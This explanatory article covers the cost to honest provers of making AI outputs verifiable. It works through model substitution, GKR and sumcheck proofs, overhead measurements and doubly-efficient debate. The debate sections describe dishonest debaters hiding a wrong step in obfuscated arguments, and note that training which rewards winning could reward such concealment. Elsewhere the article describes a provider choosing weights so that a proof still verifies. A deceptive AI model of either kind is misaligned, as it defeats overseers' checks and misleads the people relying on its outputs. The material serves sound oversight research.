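# Keeping the honest model's cost low when AI outputs must be verifiable

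## What the honest model's cost is and how it is measured

A verification scheme for AI lets a model, or the company that runs it, show someone else that an output deserves trust. Some schemes attach a mathematical proof to each reply. Others have two models argue in front of a judge, take statistical fingerprints of the computation, rely on special hardware, or train the model to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Many descend from the interactive proof, a 1985 idea in which a weaker party questions a powerful but untrusted one, then accepts or rejects its claim. In every scheme, the honest party has to do extra work beyond the task itself. The extra work can be trivial or thousands of times as much as the task, and the amount largely determines whether anyone will use the scheme.

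### Two customers and two claims

A company pays for a language model by name, sends it prompts over the provider's API (the interface through which programs exchange prompts and replies), and gets back only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the company cannot tell from the text which model wrote the reply, whether the provider compressed the model more than advertised, or whether the provider cut the answer short. Providers have a motive to cheat. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a provider that answers a fraction of requests with a cheaper model and bills for the advertised one. No single response will reveal this. The practice is usually called model substitution, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats it as a problem of asymmetric information between seller and buyer.

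The best evidence of model substitution comes from unofficial resellers of well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such resellers whose services appear in the code of 187 research papers. It audited 24 endpoints at three of them, and 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. These results are only weak evidence about the large providers, because fingerprint tests are probabilistic and a reseller is a different business from a frontier laboratory.

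The other customer is Bob, a hypothetical student in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024). While revising for an algebra exam, he asks a model about a problem he can't solve and gets the answer "42". He has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that is an average. He wants to know whether this particular answer is correct, and he doesn't care which model produced it.

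The company needs evidence that a specific model produced the output, while Bob needs evidence that the output is correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes the two and uses the term "proof of inference" for the company's kind. Solberg writes the company's claim as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the reply, F is the computation, W is the model's weights, x is the prompt and r is a random seed that the server did not choose. Bob's claim is y = F\*(x), where F\* gives the true answer to the question, regardless of who or what computes it.

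An answer's being correct doesn't imply that the advertised model produced it, or vice versa. A provider could secretly run Bob's question on a small, cheap model that also outputs 42. Bob would get the correct answer, but a customer paying for the large model would still have paid too much. The advertised model can also run exactly as promised and output 41, and a proof of inference will then correctly certify that the model produced 41, even though the answer is wrong.

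A proof of an output's origin shows only that the output came from a particular set of weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes an attack in which a provider keeps a model's architecture and parameter count but picks weights that collapse the computation into a much smaller one. The proof still verifies, so the customer needs some other reason to believe that the weights are the good ones.

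Someone also has to define correctness, which is harder for a legal contract than for algebra, where problems have a right answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers a long contract written by a model. Here, "correct" means that a competent person would approve every passage, but paying a person to read every passage costs too much.

### Provers and verifiers

The party that must convince another of a claim is the *prover*. Here that is a model or the provider running it. The *verifier* checks the claim with much less work or ability, and may be a program, a smaller model or a person. Amit and colleagues state the two guarantees that a verifier V should offer:

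- *Completeness*: there is an honest prover P\* such that, for every question x, V accepts the correct answer F\*(x) with probability 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover P, every x and every wrong answer y, V accepts y with probability at most s. The number s is the soundness error.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly looser version, which lets the honest prover fail now and then, and illustrates it with a textbook protocol. The prover claims that two networks of dots and lines differ by more than the labels on their dots. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the claim is true, a strong enough prover can always answer correctly. If it is false, the shuffled copy could have come from either network, so the prover can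 only guess, and the false claim survives one round half the time.

One round catches a false claim only half the time, which is too weak a guarantee, so the verifier repeats the question. After n rounds the soundness error is 2⁻ⁿ. Shu and colleagues require an error of at most 2⁻²³ (about one in eight million) from the protocols in their benchmark, which this protocol would reach after 23 rounds. The verifier only has to shuffle some labels each round, which takes little compute, but the honest prover has to solve a hard comparison problem all 23 times, even though its claim is true.

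### Why soundness is not enough

A verifier that rejects everything has perfect soundness. Completeness rules it out by requiring that some honest prover can convince the verifier of true claims. But the classical definition allows that prover unlimited computing power, so the model a provider actually runs may not be able to convince the verifier.

Shu and colleagues gave ten current models tasks in which the model had to get a formal verifier to accept a true claim. On the 40 tasks with several rounds of interaction, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right method but still failed in eight cases, and the related model Terra did so in seven. Sol mishandled the protocol or the tools in 44% of its failed runs, and Terra in 58%. Knowing why a claim is true and being able to defend it under the rules are separate skills, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) accordingly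 defines correctness and checkability as separate properties of a model.

Even an honest prover that can comply may not be able to afford to. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time for full cryptographic proofs at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, covered four vendors and found that none offered zkML, cryptographic proofs that a machine-learning computation ran as stated. It attributed this to the cost of generating the proofs. Provers have become much faster since that assessment in September 2026, but the incentive problem remains at any speed. A cheating provider already saves money on every swapped reply. If the honest competitor also has to pay for proofs, the price gap between them widens, and unless customers insist on proofs, the honest provider has a strong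 incentive to skip them.

A worse failure is possible in debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge: the true claim can take more work to defend than the false one. Debate works if lying is harder than refuting a lie, an assumption that Chen and colleagues trace to the original 2018 proposal and consider doubtful. A dishonest debater can produce an argument of, say, a thousand steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still have to check every step to show the judge the error. If both sides have the same budget, the dishonest debater can win by making the argument too long for the opponent to check. Training that rewards the winner will then reward hiding errors in long arguments. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate designed to avoid it.

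### How a language model produces text

Defining "extra" requires knowing what the plain task involves. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text so far. The text is divided into *tokens*, fragments that average about four characters in English. The procedure runs through a stack of layers, mostly matrix multiplications with simpler non-linear steps between them, and produces a probability for each possible next token. The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called *prefill*. Then it *decodes*: it picks one token, appends it, and runs through the layers again for the next, until the reply is complete. Decoding uses a graphics processor (GPU) inefficiently, because the chip has to fetch a great many weights from memory to compute a single token. Providers therefore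 decode many customers' replies together in a batch, so that the chip can use the weights from one fetch for all of them. Some models reduce computation with a *mixture of experts*, in which layers contain many alternative blocks of weights and a small router sends each token through only a few. By Solberg's figures, Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for any one token.

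The prover starts after the model has finished its reply, so unlike the model, it doesn't have to work token by token. Xia and colleagues note that recent systems prove a whole generated sequence at once.

### The overhead factor and its baseline

The most quoted measure of the honest prover's cost is the *overhead factor*, the time or compute spent on proving divided by that of the plain task. It depends on how efficiently the plain task runs as well as on the proof system. Suppose a proof takes 100 seconds and the plain run takes 2 seconds, so the factor is 50. If an engineer cuts the plain run to 1 second, the factor rises to 100, even though the proof has not changed and the honest provider's total time has fallen from 102 seconds to 101.

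A factor means little without its baseline, and published baselines vary. Xia and colleagues divide by the time the same step takes in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic on the same machine, and write "n/a" where they have no compatible baseline. For one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model under the proof system zkLLM, they report a factor of 341 on 1,024 tokens and 249 on 2,048. The factor is lower for the longer input because the plain run's time grew by a larger proportion than the proof's, which rose from 33.6 seconds to 47.8. Solberg reports a factor of 41 to 50, but divides by the speed of a custom engine running a modified version of the model. Because the baselines differ, the factors of 249 and 41 don't show that one system is six times better than the other. A provider deciding whether to adopt either would want to divide by the compute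 time for the same reply on its own production servers, with full batches. The plain run probably takes less compute time there than in either paper's baseline, which would make the factor higher.

The factor alone also doesn't show whether it measures time or compute. If the 100-second proof splits evenly across ten GPUs, it finishes in 10 seconds. That is five times as long as the 2-second plain run, but the proof still uses fifty times as much compute.

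### What the honest party pays with

*Compute* is the most obvious measure of cost, in GPU-seconds or money. *Latency*, the time the customer waits, matters a great deal when the customer must not act until the proof arrives, but less when the reply can be sent immediately and the proof can follow later.

*Memory* differs from both because it tends to run out before it gets expensive. A proof has to account for every intermediate value of the computation. According to *zkComposer* (2026), existing systems build a single proof for the entire model, and their memory use grows with the computation. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step (a small further round of training) of a 13-billion-parameter model took 45 gigabytes, which rules out a 40-gigabyte GPU no matter how long it is given. With another prover, DeepProve, and a model of only 270 million parameters, the host machine's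 main memory use peaked at 60 gigabytes for a 64-token input and 260 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens.

*Proof size* is a cost in storage and bandwidth, and designers can often trade it against the others. Xia and colleagues proved the same transformer block with different *commitments*, the short fingerprints that fix data such as weights so that the prover cannot change them later. Moving from fingerprints based on elliptic curves to one based on hashing made the proof about seven times larger, roughly 0.9 to 6.6 megabytes, and cut the prover's time by about a third. (The versions also used different number systems, so the commitment may not deserve all the credit.)

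In schemes that work through language, the honest model must generate extra tokens to write out an argument or answer the verifier's questions, and each token requires another decoding step.

Finally, the honest model may lose accuracy, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on a bill. Some provers require exact integer arithmetic, so the provider has to serve a rewritten model that may answer slightly worse than the original. Training a model to give answers that a weaker checker can verify may also make it correct less often, a loss known as the legibility tax.

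Some of the extra work is done once, and some is repeated for every reply. A provider commits to a model's weights once and reuses the commitment. Xia and colleagues measured DeepProve's one-off setup at 295 to 460 seconds, compared with 270 seconds to prove a 64-token input. Setup therefore more than doubles the total time for a single query, but spread over a million queries it adds less than half a millisecond to each. Other steps take a fixed amount of time but recur with each proof. In a system for proving fine-tuning steps on a 7-billion-parameter model, reopening the committed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048, so it added far more time per token for short inputs.

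The verifier's work should be counted separately, since a different party usually bears it. Amit and colleagues require the verifier to do less work than the honest prover, because otherwise it could run the honest prover's computation itself instead of interacting with the prover. The difference varies. In the same fine-tuning system, checking took 14 to 31% as long as proving. When the verifier consults people, as in the contract example, Chen and colleagues also count the questions it asks them.

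A protocol that requires little computation from the verifier can still require a lot from the prover. For a long time theorists had little reason to mind, because they assumed the prover had unlimited computing power. The stricter standard is a *doubly efficient* protocol, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length) and the verifier does far less work than the prover. Even this standard is loose for a provider with a budget. A prover that needs n² steps to prove the result of an n-step computation can qualify, and for a computation of a billion steps, that is a billion times as many steps as the computation itself.

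## The GKR protocol and the first efficient provers

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a verifier can check by questioning a prover, while doing only a polynomial amount of work in the length of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes very hard problems, such as working out which player can force a win from a given position on a large Hex board. Since the two classes are the same, a weak verifier can check answers that it could not work out for itself.

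In Shamir's protocol, the honest prover needs at least 2 to the power S·log T steps to prove the result of a computation that takes T steps and S bits of memory, according to MIT's lecture notes *GKR Protocol* (2026). A program that runs for about a million steps (2²⁰) in 20 bits of memory finishes in a moment on any computer, but proving its result would take at least 2⁴⁰⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum point out in *Delegating Computation* (2017) that scaling the early protocols down to easy tasks still leaves the honest prover with super-polynomial work, even for programs whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

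Complexity theorists allowed the prover unlimited computing power. Cryptographers wanted provers that finished in reasonable time, but they could give the honest prover a secret that made its job easy, such as the prime factors of a number it had chosen itself. A provider answering a prompt has no such secret, because the customer chose the input. According to *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011), interactive proofs had had little practical impact because of how much computation the honest prover had to do.

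### A prover without magic

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum first presented the GKR protocol, named for their initials, in 2008. Its honest prover runs in polynomial time. They called such a prover a "muggle", J.K. Rowling's word for a person without magic.

GKR applies to a computation in the form of an *arithmetic circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before it. The numbers belong to a *finite field*, for instance the whole numbers from 0 to 100, with every result reduced modulo 101. For a circuit of S gates in d layers and an input of n numbers, the theorem gives these costs:

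- The prover's time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's time is n multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S.
- The two parties exchange an amount of data proportional to d, up to powers of log S.

Completeness is perfect, and the soundness error of a single run is at most one half, however much computing power a cheating prover has.

The verifier saves a lot of work only if the circuit is shallow. If a billion gates are arranged in a hundred layers, its work stays close to the length of the input, but if they form a single chain, the depth d is a billion and checking the proof saves no work over running the computation. Language models suit the protocol because a prover can process all the tokens of a finished reply in parallel, which makes the circuit very wide and comparatively shallow.

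The circuit also needs a short description from which the verifier can work out how the gates connect, because reading the whole circuit would take the verifier too long. Without such a description, the verifier can study the circuit in advance, but this takes at least as long as reading every gate, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the verifier can safely use what it learns for only one proof. The computation must also consist entirely of arithmetic. Chen and colleagues note that the classical results don't apply to a computation that consults a human judge, which is one reason for the interest in debate.

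### One random point instead of a million values

Suppose a layer has a million gates and the prover gives the wrong value for one of them. A verifier that checks one gate at random has a one-in-a-million chance of catching the error. GKR avoids this problem by turning the layer's values into a polynomial, so that an error in one gate changes the polynomial almost everywhere.

To build the polynomial, we label the layer's gates in binary and treat each binary digit as a variable. The *multilinear extension* of the layer is the only polynomial that equals each gate's value at that gate's label and never raises a variable to a power above 1. For two gates with labels 0 and 1 and values 1 and 2, it is 1 + k, where k is the label's single digit. For the matrix A = [[1,2],[3,4]], with row i and column k numbered from 0, it is 1 + 2i + k. The variables can also take values other than 0 and 1. At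 i = 2 and k = 5, where the matrix has no entry, the polynomial equals 10.

Two different polynomials of total degree D agree on at most a fraction D/q of all points, where q is the number of elements in the field (the Schwartz–Zippel lemma). A layer of a million gates needs 20 variables, and if two versions of it differ in even one gate, their extensions agree on at most 20/q of the points. Solberg draws the challenges for this part of the proof from a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements, so one random point is practically certain to reveal the error.

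But evaluating the extension at that point requires all million gate values, which the verifier doesn't have. It has to get the answer from the prover, who might lie.

### Sumcheck on one entry of a matrix product

The *sumcheck* protocol helps the verifier detect a lie by reducing a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a polynomial's value at one random point. One entry of a matrix product is an example small enough to work through by hand.

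Let A = [[1,2],[3,4]] and B = [[5,6],[7,8]]. The top-left entry of AB is 1·5 + 2·7 = 19. The top row of A has the extension 1 + k, and the left column of B has the extension 5 + 2k, so the entry equals g(0) + g(1), where

g(k) = (1 + k)(5 + 2k) = 5 + 7k + 2k².

The protocol then runs as follows.

1. The prover claims that the entry is 19 and sends the polynomial g.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 5 + 14 = 19.
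3. The verifier picks a random challenge, say r = 3, and computes 5 + 21 + 18 = 44 from the polynomial it received.
4. The verifier goes back to the matrices. At k = 3 the row's extension is 4 and the column's is 11. Since 4·11 = 44, it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims 20. It can't send g, because g(0) + g(1) is 19 and the verifier would reject, so it has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 2. That polynomial can agree with g for at most two values of k, because their difference also has degree at most 2. In a field of 101 elements, the random challenge therefore exposes the prover with probability at least 99/101, or about 98%.

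The verifier must not reveal the challenge too early. A prover that expected r to be 2 or 3 could send 31 + 19k + 40k². Modulo 101, this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 20, as the false claim requires, and its value at 3 is 44, so it would pass. It would fail for every challenge except 2 and 3. When no live verifier is available, provers usually compute the challenge from a hash of everything they have sent so far, a method called Fiat–Shamir. They can then send the whole proof at once, but soundness depends on an assumption about the hash function that the interactive version of GKR does not need.

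With only two terms to add, the protocol saves nothing. With 4,096 terms, the label k has 12 binary digits, and the protocol has one round for each. In each round, the prover sums over all settings of the remaining digits and sends the result as a quadratic in the current digit. The verifier checks the quadratic against the previous round's value, then replaces the current digit with a random number. It receives three numbers per round, or 36 in total.

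The prover's work also stays small because the sum halves each round, from 2,048 terms to 1,024 and so on down to one. That makes 4,095 terms in all for each value the prover has to compute. To compute the terms quickly, the prover keeps one table of values for the row and another for the column. After each challenge r, it merges neighbouring entries a and b into (1 − r)a + rb, so each table halves as well. The honest prover takes only a small multiple of the time it took to compute the entry.

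### From the output back to the input

GKR uses a sumcheck for every layer of the circuit. The prover first states the output, and the verifier picks a random point at which to evaluate the output layer's extension. The value there is a weighted sum over the layer's gates. Each gate's value comes from two gates in the previous layer, so the parties can rewrite the sum in terms of that layer, using a factor that is 1 if a gate takes its inputs from a given pair and 0 otherwise. They then run a sumcheck on this larger sum. At the end, the verifier needs the values of the previous layer's extension at two random points, and the prover supplies both.

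The parties merge the two claims, because following up each one separately would double the number of claims at every layer, to more than a billion after 30 layers. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable that gives the extension's values along the line through the two points, and the verifier picks a random point on that line. This leaves one claim about the previous layer, and the parties repeat the process until they reach the input. The verifier has the input, so it can check the final claim itself.

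Earlier protocols turned the entire computation into one algebraic expression. Goldwasser and colleagues say their prover does less work because it handles the computation one layer at a time. The verifier never sees the values of the intermediate gates, although the prover must still compute them all.

### Checking a whole matrix product

The circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way has n³ multiplication gates, and a GKR prover has to account for each one. Other methods can check a matrix product with far less computation.

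One of them, Freivalds' check, requires no work from the honest prover beyond computing the product. The prover sends the claimed product D, and the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Dx. With the matrices above and x = (1, 10), Bx is (65, 87) and A(Bx) is (239, 543). If D is the true product, [[19,22],[43,50]], Dx is also (239, 543). If the prover had written 20 in the top-left corner of D, the first entry of Dx would have been 240 instead of 239. The verifier does three matrix-by-vector multiplications, which take about 3n² steps.

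The drawback is that the verifier needs all of D. A language model multiplies many matrices in succession, so the prover would have to send every intermediate result. That is a lot of data, and it may reveal things the provider wants to keep secret.

*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gave a protocol that avoids sending them. The verifier picks a random point (i, j) and evaluates the extension of D there. If D is correct, the result equals the sum over k of A's extension at (i, k) times B's extension at (k, j). A single sumcheck over k checks this equality. In the small example, with i = 2 and j = 5, A's extension becomes 5 + k and B's becomes 10 + 2k, so the sum is 5·10 + 6·12 = 122. The extension of the true product is 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij, which also equals 122 at this point. If the prover changed the bottom-right entry from 50 to 51, the extension would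 give 132.

After the sumcheck, the verifier still has to check claims about A and B at random points. If A is the product of two earlier matrices, the same protocol can check the claim about A, so the prover doesn't have to send A. Thaler's example is raising a matrix to the power 2ᵏ by squaring it k times. Freivalds' check would require sending about k·n² numbers, while Thaler's protocol requires n² for the answer plus a few for each of roughly k·log n rounds. For the related problem of finding the diameter of a network with a million nodes, he estimates kilobytes of communication, compared with terabytes for sending the matrices.

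The honest prover can compute the product with any algorithm. It then combines the rows of A into a single row and the columns of B into a single column. Each step takes about n² multiplications. The sumcheck itself has only n terms. The extra work is about 3n², including n² in case the prover also evaluates D's extension. For n = 4,096, that is 50 million multiplications on top of 69 billion, or about 0.07%.

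Thaler's measurements show the same pattern. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds in ordinary integer arithmetic or 9.11 seconds in field arithmetic, and the proof added 0.03 seconds. For 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, the integer product took 18.23 seconds and the proof added 0.13, so the overhead fell from 1.4% to 0.7% of the integer time. The verifier took 0.67 seconds for the smaller product and 2.89 for the larger, more than twenty times as long as the prover's extra work. These percentages somewhat understate the overhead relative to optimized code, because the baseline is a simple, sequential multiplication program.

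The overhead also depends on the shape of the matrices. In a language model, one matrix holds the n × n weights, and the other has one row for each of t tokens. The product takes t·n² multiplications, but the prover has to blend the weight matrix once, which takes n² multiplications regardless of t. The overhead is therefore about 1/t + 2/n. With n = 4,096, it is the same 0.07% for 4,096 tokens and 1.6% for 64 tokens, while for a single token the proof takes as much work as the product. This is a good reason to prove a whole reply at once.

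### General provers reach linear time

Language models also contain steps that are not matrix products, and a prover needs a more general method for those. The 2008 theorem guaranteed a polynomial-time prover, but the polynomial was large. According to Thaler, a straightforward implementation takes time of at least order S³ for a circuit of S gates, or about 10¹⁸ steps for a million gates, because each layer's sum ranges over every combination of a gate with two possible inputs.

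Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, brought this down to order S·log S. Each gate has only one actual pair of inputs, so almost all of the combinations contribute zero, and their prover skips them. For a million gates, S·log S is about 20 million. They still didn't consider the general-purpose version practical for everyday use. The prover's speed varied by five orders of magnitude across the problems and techniques they tested, and they argued that it was worth designing specialized protocols for important problems.

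Thaler removed the remaining logarithmic factor in 2013 for circuits with regular wiring. He applied sumcheck to a different polynomial with fewer variables, which let the prover reuse work from one round in the next. His prover was 200 to 250 times faster than the 2011 implementation and less than ten times slower than a program that evaluated the circuit without a proof. For the circuit of a 512 × 512 matrix product, evaluation took 6.07 seconds and the prover took 37.85 seconds. A further refinement cut the prover's time to 22.98 seconds, still almost four times the evaluation time. His special-purpose protocol for matrix multiplication adds about one percent to the plain computation.

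The general prover may also have to store the whole circuit. For a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this means storing 69 billion gate values, although each matrix has only 17 million entries. Thaler predicted that as provers got faster, they would run out of memory long before they ran out of time. A recent example is the fine-tuning proof that doesn't fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU.

The logarithmic factor remained for circuits with irregular wiring until 2019, when *Libra*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, introduced a prover that takes linear time on any layered circuit. It splits each layer's sumcheck into two, one for each of a gate's inputs, so each has half as many variables. The prover fills in the tables it needs in one pass over the gates, then halves them each round, as in the matrix example. Libra also adds small random polynomials to the prover's messages to hide its secret values.

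Linear time means a fixed amount of work per gate, but that amount can be large and the circuit can have many gates. Xie and colleagues tested Libra on 511 evaluations of SHA-256, a standard hash function. Libra took 201 seconds, the fastest of the seven systems they compared, and the next fastest took 360. An ordinary processor computes the same number of hashes in about a millisecond. Hash functions are an especially bad case because they shuffle and combine individual bits, and expressing each of those operations as arithmetic takes several gates.

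### Why isn't proving a language model nearly free?

Solberg's proofs of language model inference take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. The overhead ought to be much lower, because matrix multiplication dominates the work of running a language model, as Xia and colleagues note, and proving a large matrix product adds a fraction of a percent to the work of computing it.

Slow arithmetic in the matrix protocol can't account for most of the factor of 41. GPUs multiply the small numbers in a neural network much faster than they multiply elements of a large field. But even if each of the prover's 3n² multiplications took a thousand times as long as one in the model, for n = 4,096 they would add only about 73% to the time needed to compute the product. A likely source of the remaining overhead is committing to data, which the prover in Thaler's matrix protocol never has to do because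 the verifier already has A and B. In the systems that *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) surveys, most of the prover's work is committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed.

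## Doubly-efficient debate between two models

GKR can prove a matrix product because the computation consists entirely of additions and multiplications, but nobody can write a lawyer's opinion of an indemnity clause that way. Many tasks given to AI models mix ordinary computation with questions that need this kind of judgment. Theorists model the person who answers those questions as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a computation can query but not inspect.

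### Why classical proofs fail with a human judge

Suppose a model claims that a competent lawyer would approve all 200 clauses of a contract. If the clauses are numbered in binary, the lawyer's verdicts have a multilinear extension, as the gate values in GKR do. At the end of a sumcheck, the verifier would need that polynomial's value at a random point, perhaps one whose first coordinate is 5 instead of 0 or 1. The lawyer can't supply that value, because no clause has that number. The verifier could compute it from all 200 verdicts, but collecting them is the work the proof was supposed to avoid.

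A proof system *relativizes* if it still works when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Shamir's protocol does not relativize. In fact, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle. The contract illustrates the difficulty. If the lawyer would reject only one clause, a verifier that asks about ten clauses at random has a 5% chance of finding it. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

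A second model that is rewarded in training for exposing the first model's errors can point out the bad clause, so the verifier needs to ask the lawyer only one question.

### The 2018 proposal

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. They proved that such a debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge, and this result relativizes.

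The debate can run as a binary search. Model A claims that a long computation ends in "yes" and states what the computer's memory holds at the midpoint. Model B says which half contains an error, and the two repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, they have narrowed a dispute over a million steps to a single step, which the judge checks. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs only 100 rounds, so the judge's job is still easy. But A has to know what the memory holds after 2⁹⁹ steps, which no real model could work out. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

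### Putting a limit on the honest debater

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define *doubly-efficient debate* so that the honest debater must run in polynomial time, while its opponent may have unlimited computing power. Debater A argues for "yes" and debater B argues for "no". Completeness means that when the true answer is yes, an honest A gets the verifier to accept with probability at least c, whatever B does. Soundness means that when the true answer is no, an honest B keeps that probability to at most s, whatever A does. Here c is above one half and s is below it. The definition partly answers an objection from Chen and colleagues, who say that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. It still requires an honest debater, but that debater can have less computing power than its opponent.

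The theorems concern a procedure that runs in T steps, uses S bits of memory, and includes questions of length l for the judge. O(T) means at most a fixed multiple of T, and O(1) means at most a fixed number.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Questions to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge always gives the same answer | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| The same, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
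| Judge's answers vary, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

*Cross-examination* means questioning a separate copy of a debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. With a language model, this only requires removing the earlier messages from its context. Cross-examination lets the verifier read only selected parts of a long record.

With a consistent judge, each honest debater runs the procedure once, and the honest side always wins. The log T factor, about 20 for a million steps, accounts for tracking positions in the record.

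The debaters also need to know what the judge would say at each step. During training they predict this from what they have already learned, so only the verifier's questions take up human time. After training, the debate runs without people, and the user trusts A's output unless B points out a flaw. The provider still pays to run both models for every answer.

### The contract, step by step

The contract example comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who point out that a misplaced comma can cost a company millions. With invented details, the cross-examination protocol would run like this:

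1. Model A writes the contract and a record of how to check it. For each clause, the record lists the definitions that the clause relies on, explains why it is sound and predicts the lawyer's verdict.
2. Model B goes through the record and names one entry as wrong. It might choose clause 137, which gives the buyer "30 days" to cancel without specifying calendar days or business days. B also names the other passages that the lawyer needs to see.
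3. The lawyer reads clause 137 and those passages. If the clause is acceptable, A wins. If it isn't, B wins.

If every clause is sound, A wins no matter which one B picks, but an honest B can find an unsound clause by doing the checks itself. The lawyer answers only one question, even if the contract has 20,000 clauses.

The models, though, may have to write a record far longer than the contract. If each of the 200 clauses takes 50 tokens and each justification takes 500, A writes 110,000 tokens to deliver a contract of 10,000. If B's checks are as long as A's justifications, together they generate 21 times as many tokens as the plain task. The O(T log T) bound doesn't show this increase because T counts the steps of the full checkable procedure. A model that can draft a good contract without spelling out its reasons must still spell them out for the debate. This version of the theorem also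 takes the contract as given, so the bound excludes the work of drafting it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the same burden for software. The model that writes the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The judge can do far less work than the debaters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that if a circuit of s gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most log s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. One debater writes out the value of every gate and the other points to a wrong one. The bound covers only what the judge reads, and the proof puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

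### When the judge's answers vary

Real judges disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. Small changes in how often they say yes can add up over many steps, and the constant K in the table bounds the total effect. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the probability of a yes by at most δ on every question changes the probability that the final answer is yes by less than Kδ.

K is large for a contract that needs the lawyer's approval on every clause. If the chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9% on each of 200 clauses, the chance that all of them pass falls to about 82%. K is therefore about 200 and K² is about 40,000, so asking the lawyer about every clause would take less time. In general, the theorem saves human time only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

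The 2023 paper illustrates this version of the protocol with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. At each step that calls for judgement, A states a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum decides which answer goes into the record, so neither debater can control the result. If B objects, the verifier asks human raters, and A wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

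The verifier accepts a true claim at least 3/5 of the time and a false one at most 2/5 of the time, so the honest side's advantage is modest. To get the right result with 99% probability, the provider would have to run roughly 130 debates and take the majority verdict.

The constants are also too large for anyone to run the published protocol as written. Even with K = 1, the verifier collects about 20 million human judgements to settle one objection. In a procedure of a million steps, an honest debater that estimates probabilities by sampling would draw about 80 million samples for each judgement. The constants only have to make the proof work, and the researchers' computer-checked version in Lean uses different ones. A language model that can state a well-calibrated probability directly wouldn't need the sampling.

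### Obfuscated arguments

The 2023 protocol only works for arguments that A can write out in full. The original proposal was intended to let debaters explore a small part of a much larger argument. A would state a few sub-claims, B would attack one of them, and A would defend it with further sub-claims until the judge could settle one directly.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that obfuscated arguments defeat this plan in practice. They ran debates between people on physics questions, and as far as they could tell, the dishonest side could build such an argument for every question they studied.

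Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has none. It picks a number X and argues that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these sub-claims is false, but the honest debater can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. Whichever range the debate moves to, the dishonest debater splits it again. The smaller prime lies among about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates, so an honest debater that guesses at each of about 1,024 halvings has about a 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴ chance of reaching the factor.

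In this debate, a fast test is enough to learn the truth, and a debater can lie just as quickly by splitting a range in two. Refuting the lie takes much more computation, because the rules require the honest debater to factor the number. The 2018 theorem doesn't account for this work because it assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

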